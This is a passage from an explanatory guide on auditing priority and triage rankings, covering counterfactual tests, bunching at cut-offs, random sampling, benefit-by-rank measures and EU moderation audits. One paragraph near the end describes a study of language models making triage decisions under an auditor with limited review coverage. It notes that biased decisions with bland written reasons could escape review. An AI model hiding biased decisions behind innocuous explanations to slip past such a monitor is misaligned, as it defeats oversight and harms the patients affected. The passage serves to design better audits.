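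Independent judges disagree with one another, so the auditor should have two people rate each file and report how often they agree. The judges also read the same record as the software, so if nobody wrote down a patient's chest pain, they will miss it too.

### Step 5: Change one detail that shouldn't matter

An auditor can take a real case, change one detail that the policy treats as irrelevant, such as the patient's name, and run both versions through the system. Researchers used this method to show that describing an emergency patient as a frequent visitor could move them back in the queue. The most useful result is the number of places the case moves, because a one-point change in score can move it fifty places where many cases have similar scores and none where few do.

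Language models may answer differently when they get the same note twice, so the test needs a baseline. If the order of two patients flips in 4% of exact repeats and in 6% of repeats with a new name, the name accounts for about two of those six percentage points.

A detail can also affect the order without being an input. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for risk and produces monthly priority lists for local childhood offices. Its designers deliberately left out Indigenous status, so changing that detail in a child's record would not have changed the score. Indigenous children still received higher risk scores than other children, presumably because other facts in their records were correlated with being Indigenous. Only a comparison between groups can reveal this difference, and that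 requires a record of which children are Indigenous. The auditors recommended collecting that information for evaluation but keeping it out of the model.

### Step 6: Look for bunching at the cut-offs

If people or staff change answers to get past a cut-off, too many cases will score just on the favourable side, as happened in Colombia's poverty survey. To check for this, an auditor needs detailed scores, the dates each cut-off applied and, ideally, a record of who entered each answer. Suppose about 100 cases should fall at each score near a cut-off of 50. If 160 cases score 50 and 40 score 49, about 60 have probably moved up. If the operator then raises the cut-off to 55 and the cluster moves with it, an innocent explanation such as rounding becomes very unlikely.

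This test doesn't show who changed the answers or whether the change was wrong, since staff may be changing them to help people whom the form treats badly. It also works poorly where a score has only a few values. Australia's priority points run from 0 to 7, so an auditor there would learn more by comparing how often different assessors tick "urgently needs ongoing support" for similar clients. The test can also miss inflated answers if a list has no cut-offs, because the inflated scores can be spread over the whole range instead of bunching.

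### Step 7: Serve a random slice

In a queue that never clears, nobody attends to the people at the bottom, so the operator learns little about them. The operator can learn more by having staff serve a small random share of cases regardless of rank.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and the service sees the top 200. It then sees 40 of the other 800, chosen at random, and finds that 2 have serious problems. That is 5% of the sample, and 5% of 800 is 40, so the best estimate is that the ranking placed 40 serious cases below the cutoff. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two cases. If the true rate were 0.6%, a sample of 40 would contain two or more serious cases about one time in 40, and if it were 17%, the sample would contain two or fewer about as rarely. The 95% range therefore runs from about 5 missed cases to about 135.

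To see what that means for the ranking, suppose 60 of the top 200 were serious.

| Sample from the other 800 | Serious cases found | Estimated serious cases below the line | 95% range | Share of all serious cases that the ranking caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2 | 40 | 5 to 135 | 60% (31% to 92%) |
| 200 | 10 | 40 | 19 to 72 | 60% (45% to 76%) |

With a sample of 40, the service can't tell a very good ranking from a poor one. With 200, it can rule out both a nearly perfect ranking and one that misses a large majority of the serious cases. The range for 200 is slightly too wide because the calculation ignores that the sample covers a quarter of the group. Even if none of the 40 had a serious problem, there could still be about 70 serious cases among the 800.

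A service that can't spare 200 places at once can draw 40 people a week and combine the results from five weeks, as long as the model and the mix of applicants stay the same. It can also sample some groups more heavily if it records everyone's chance of selection. If it draws 20 of the 100 people just below the line and 20 of the remaining 700, a single serious case found in the first group adds 5 to the estimate, while one found in the second adds 35. Meta's bandit algorithm also sends some low-ranked posts to reviewers, but it favours posts with uncertain predictions, so an auditor would need to know each post's chance of selection to scale up the results.

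If 15% of the next 40 people in the ranking had serious problems, seeing them instead of the slice would have found six serious cases rather than two, so the slice delays help for about four people who needed it. They wait so that the service can learn something that mainly helps later applicants. In a medical trial, doctors are meant to be unsure which treatment is better, but here the operator thinks the people it passes over need help more than those in the slice.

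A ranking without a random slice also harms people, and nobody measures that harm. If the audit led to a correction that caught a quarter of the 40 missed cases, it would help 10 people in every later round of 1,000 applicants. This justifies the slice only if the operator actually changes the model, and the argument is weaker still in an emergency department, where a short delay can kill. A nurse there could recheck a few randomly chosen low-priority patients in the waiting room without changing anyone's place in the queue. Other services could phone people in the slice first and offer a full appointment only to those who seem to need one, although a phone call will miss some problems. A service that already fills some places by lottery, as Jain and his co-authors recommend, already has part of the slice, but only for the people who enter the draw.

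### Do the people at the top gain most?

The slice measures need, but some services promise to put first the people whom attention will help most. Testing that promise requires a measure of how benefit changes down the list. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, describe one called AUTOC, the area under the targeting operator characteristic curve. For any share u of the list,

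TOC(u) = average benefit among the top u − average benefit among everyone

AUTOC is the average of TOC over every u from just above 0 to 1. It is positive if people near the top gain more than average, and zero if rank is unrelated to benefit. For the four invented patients A, B, C and D, whose benefits were 5, 20, 8 and 1 percentage points (an average of 8.5), AUTOC gives these results.

| Order | TOC, top 1 | TOC, top 2 | TOC, top 3 | TOC, all 4 | AUTOC |
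| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By benefit: B, C, A, D | 11.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.9 |
| By need: A, B, C, D | −3.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| By waiting time: D, C, B, A | −7.5 | −4 | 1.2 | 0 | −2.6 |

AUTOC is the right test only for a policy of ranking by benefit, so the low figure for need isn't a fault in a service that has promised to rank by need.

The table gives each patient's benefit, but in practice we can't observe it, because we can't see the same person both with and without attention. A randomised trial can estimate the average benefit for a group instead. Suppose a trial gives prompt attention to a random half of 1,000 people, and 80% of them do well, compared with 70% of the rest. The average benefit is 10 points. Among the 100 people with the highest scores, 90% of those who got prompt attention do well, compared with 50% of the others. Their average benefit is 40 points,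 so TOC at the top tenth is 40 − 10 = 30 points.

Ordinary logs can't replace the trial. In a strictly ranked queue, everyone at the top gets prompt attention, so there is no similar group that waited to compare them with. Data from a service that didn't follow the ranking strictly can work if the records contain everything that influenced both who got attention and how they did afterwards, but an auditor can rarely be sure of this. For example, if nurses hurried along patients who looked grey and didn't record it, prompt attention will seem to do less good than it does, because it went to sicker patients. Giving some attention to people picked at random helps only with the bottom of the list, since the test also needs some high-ranked people who waited.

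Real differences in benefit may also be hard to detect. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested ranking rules on two large trials of blood-pressure treatment and found no significant evidence that benefit varied between patients, whereas Inoue's team reported a large advantage from choosing patients for such treatment by estimated benefit. Yadlowsky's team did find clear differences in a large advertising trial. Their simulations suggest that AUTOC detects differences best when only a small share of people, perhaps a tenth, respond differently from the rest. When benefit varies across most of the list, the Qini coefficient, a related measure that gives less weight to the very top, does better.

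Both measures assume that each person either gets help or doesn't. *Precedence-Aware Resource Allocation* (Gilster and Tang, 2026) extends AUTOC to cover help that comes in stages, such as a phone call followed by a home visit. In its example, one person gains 1 from the first stage and 5 from the second, while another gains 2 and then 3. With one unit of help to give, the second person should get it. With two, the first person should get both, for a total gain of 6, and the second person should get none. No single ranked list is right for both budgets, so an auditor who checks such a service against one list will count some correct decisions as errors.

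### Step 8: Repeat after every change

A new model, a different cut-off, a redesigned form or the loss of two nurses can each change who gets help, so an audit describes only the service as it was at the time. Before switching models, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same week of cases, serve people in the old model's order and see whose place would have changed. After the switch, it repeats the audit steps that use real waits, since the comparison doesn't show how staff will react to the new model. It also needs to repeat them when staffing changes, because with fewer places people must rank higher to get help.

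Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that a service review its tool if the tool's sensitivity, the share of urgent cases it recognises, differs between groups by more than 5%. With small groups, this rule would raise many false alarms. If the tool recognises 85% of urgent patients in both groups and the auditor checks 100 urgent patients from each, chance alone will produce a gap of more than five percentage points about one time in three. With 1,000 from each group, that would almost never happen. Performance can also decline without any deliberate change, so the operator needs a fixed date for the next audit.

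### Inside a child-welfare priority list

Few outsiders have had enough access to carry out even half of these steps. One exception is the Latin American child-welfare audit of 2019 and 2020. An international funder prompted it, the ministry responsible agreed to it, and auditors from an organisation called Eticas saw the system's data under a confidentiality agreement.

The audit team found that the score predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families. It tested five possible proxies and found that the system used this one because the model could predict it best, not because it came closest to a violation of children's rights. The system also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its training data had included none of them.

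The developers reported an AUC of 0.94. At the threshold the system used, it flagged 73% of the children who later entered such a programme. Only about 3 children in 1,000 entered one, so among 100,000 children, a list of the top 5% would contain 5,000 names, including about 220 children whom the state later separated from their families. The list may still be useful, but "94%" would give a caseworker the wrong idea of its accuracy.

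These findings concern the rule and the score. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report whether local offices followed the list or how long the children on it waited. The institutions that commissioned the audit received the report in March 2020 and never released it, so the auditors published an anonymised account six years later and can't say whether anyone adopted their recommendations. They also stand to benefit from their argument that funders should require the kind of audit Eticas performs, but their details are specific enough to be useful.

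Auditors often cannot get access to the system they want to check. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, which the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access. In 2024 it published its method and its human rights findings instead. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of working systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia in ten years.

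### Auditing the fast lane for trusted flaggers

Large platforms in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, which makes moderation the best-funded area for this kind of check. BDO audited X for the period from August 2024 to June 2025. To test whether trusted flaggers got priority, its auditors questioned X's staff, read the procedure, looked at how the intake system labelled trusted flaggers' notices and followed one notice through the process. They gave X a positive conclusion. BDO reports no comparison between the waits of trusted flaggers and those of ordinary users, so the evidence shows that X had a priority process but not that it shortened waits.

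In its audit of X, BDO did not test whether the company met its duty to handle all notices in a timely and objective way, because the European Commission was already investigating X over that duty. BDO gave a negative overall opinion because it could not test this and nine other obligations.

DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) points out that X changed auditors after FTI Consulting wrote a relatively critical first report, while the other companies kept theirs. X may have had other reasons, but any auditor has some incentive to be gentle if the company it audits can replace it. Auditors still find fault, and according to KPMG, they gave the most negative opinions in the 2025 round on content moderation duties, where trusted flaggers were one of the main problem areas.

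Google (2025) complained that a single negative finding makes the whole audit opinion negative, although its auditors had found compliance with 94% of the obligations they examined. The objection is reasonable, and a pass leaves out as much detail as a fail. A regulator would learn more from the share of trusted notices that waited longer than the typical ordinary notice.

In *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues trace these weaknesses to methods that come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. They studied how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok assessed compliance with rules on recommendations and advertising, and propose that auditors create simulated users and watch how the system treats them. For a review queue, auditors could use trusted and ordinary accounts to report the same kind of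 post, then compare how long the replies take. This test would take up reviewers' time and require finding real violations to report.

The EU's monitoring of hate speech comes close to such a check. Outside organisations report content, and the monitors check whether platforms review it within 24 hours. Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code* reports that most platforms reviewed a majority of notices within that time in the first round under the revised code. Many cases were disputed or counted as errors, partly because the monitoring bodies had misused the reporting channels. The monitoring tests speed fairly well, but it doesn't test whether platforms reviewed the most serious reports first.

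Public data on moderation decisions are of limited help, despite their size. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyzes all 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight platforms sent to an EU database for the second half of 2025. All eight platforms' records had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness, and some platforms gave conflicting information in their separate public reports. The paper measures the delay from a decision to its entry in the database, which doesn't show how long a report waited for a decision.

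Trusted flaggers can see part of the queue on some platforms. e-Enfance (2026), a French child-protection organisation, reports that Meta, TikTok, Discord and eBay have portals where trusted flaggers can follow their notices. Snapchat, Google, Telegram and WhatsApp guarantee priority in principle, but flaggers can't track a notice's progress.

### What each kind of access allows

| What the auditor has | What it can test |
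| --- | --- |
| Published rules and totals | Whether the claims are clear enough to fail |
| Test cases sent from outside | Response times, and some changes of one detail |
| Logs of categories and times | Inversions, waits, people who left |
| Detailed scores and cut-offs | Bunching |
| Case files and independent judges | Misread cases, differences between groups |
| A copy of the model to run | Changes of one detail, old version against new |
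| A say in who gets served | Missed cases, and benefit by rank |

Researchers who work inside a service have easier access to its records. Sangal and colleagues, who worked at Yale and its hospital, could take times and triage levels directly from electronic records. Regulators can demand documents but may not have clinicians to judge files, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman didn't test the clinical results of Australia's aged-care tool. The Australian National Audit Office could examine the wider assessment system, but lists this only as a potential audit.

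The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok didn't give outside researchers adequate access to public data, such as the number of comments on a post, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Even full access to public data would not let researchers see the review queue. For that, they would have to use a separate procedure for requesting internal data.

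### Cost and privacy

Once the logs exist, an analyst can count inversions in a few days. Judging need takes much longer. If two clinicians each review 200 files at 20 minutes a file, they use more than 130 hours that they could have spent with patients. A small service might count inversions every month, have people judge files once a year, and share the cost of testing a model with other services that use it.

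Auditors who don't have time to review every decision also have to choose which to review first. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated triage decisions by language models, with an auditor reviewing them. Limiting the auditor to one review per turn cut the share of cases it reviewed from 100% to 65.6%, but it spotted bias about as well in the cases it did review. The auditor recovered most of the lost coverage by starting with refusals and with decisions whose written reasons mentioned a protected characteristic such as race. A real audit team could do the same, but should keep part of its time for cases picked at random, because a biased decision with a bland explanation would otherwise go to the back of the queue.

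Comparing groups requires sensitive data. For *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon and colleagues compared cases in inner and outer Toronto by joining a child-welfare agency's case notes to records that included the carers' postal codes. Removing such details protects people but also limits what an auditor can find. The EU's moderation database holds no personal information and doesn't let researchers link a record to a particular post, so they can't check whether the post deserved its treatment. As a common compromise, auditors work on the operator's own computers, with names removed from the data, and take away only totals. Totals can still identify someone in a very small group, so a service may have to combine several months of data before publishing them.

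### Publishing the rule without helping people game it

An operator can publish most of what an audit uses without giving anyone a way to move up the queue. Applicants can check whether the service follows its stated priorities if they have those priorities in testable form, waits by category, inversion rates and the results of the random slice. They can't use this information to work out which answer is worth two points. Publishing the exact weights is riskier, because applicants could tailor their answers to them. The operator can give the weights to auditors immediately and publish them once they are no longer in use, so that outsiders can check past decisions. The delay should be short, because people who lost out under an old formula may have a deadline for challenging the result.

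Individual applicants need more specific information. A notice can list the facts the service used and explain which of them raised or lowered the person's priority, so that a widow who lives alone can see that nobody recorded this. An online calculator would explain more, but it would also let an adviser try different answers until the result improved. Australia's priority points are already public, so a calculator for them would reveal little new. For a trained model, it is safer to publish a few worked examples of invented people with their places in the queue, and to change the examples whenever the model changes.
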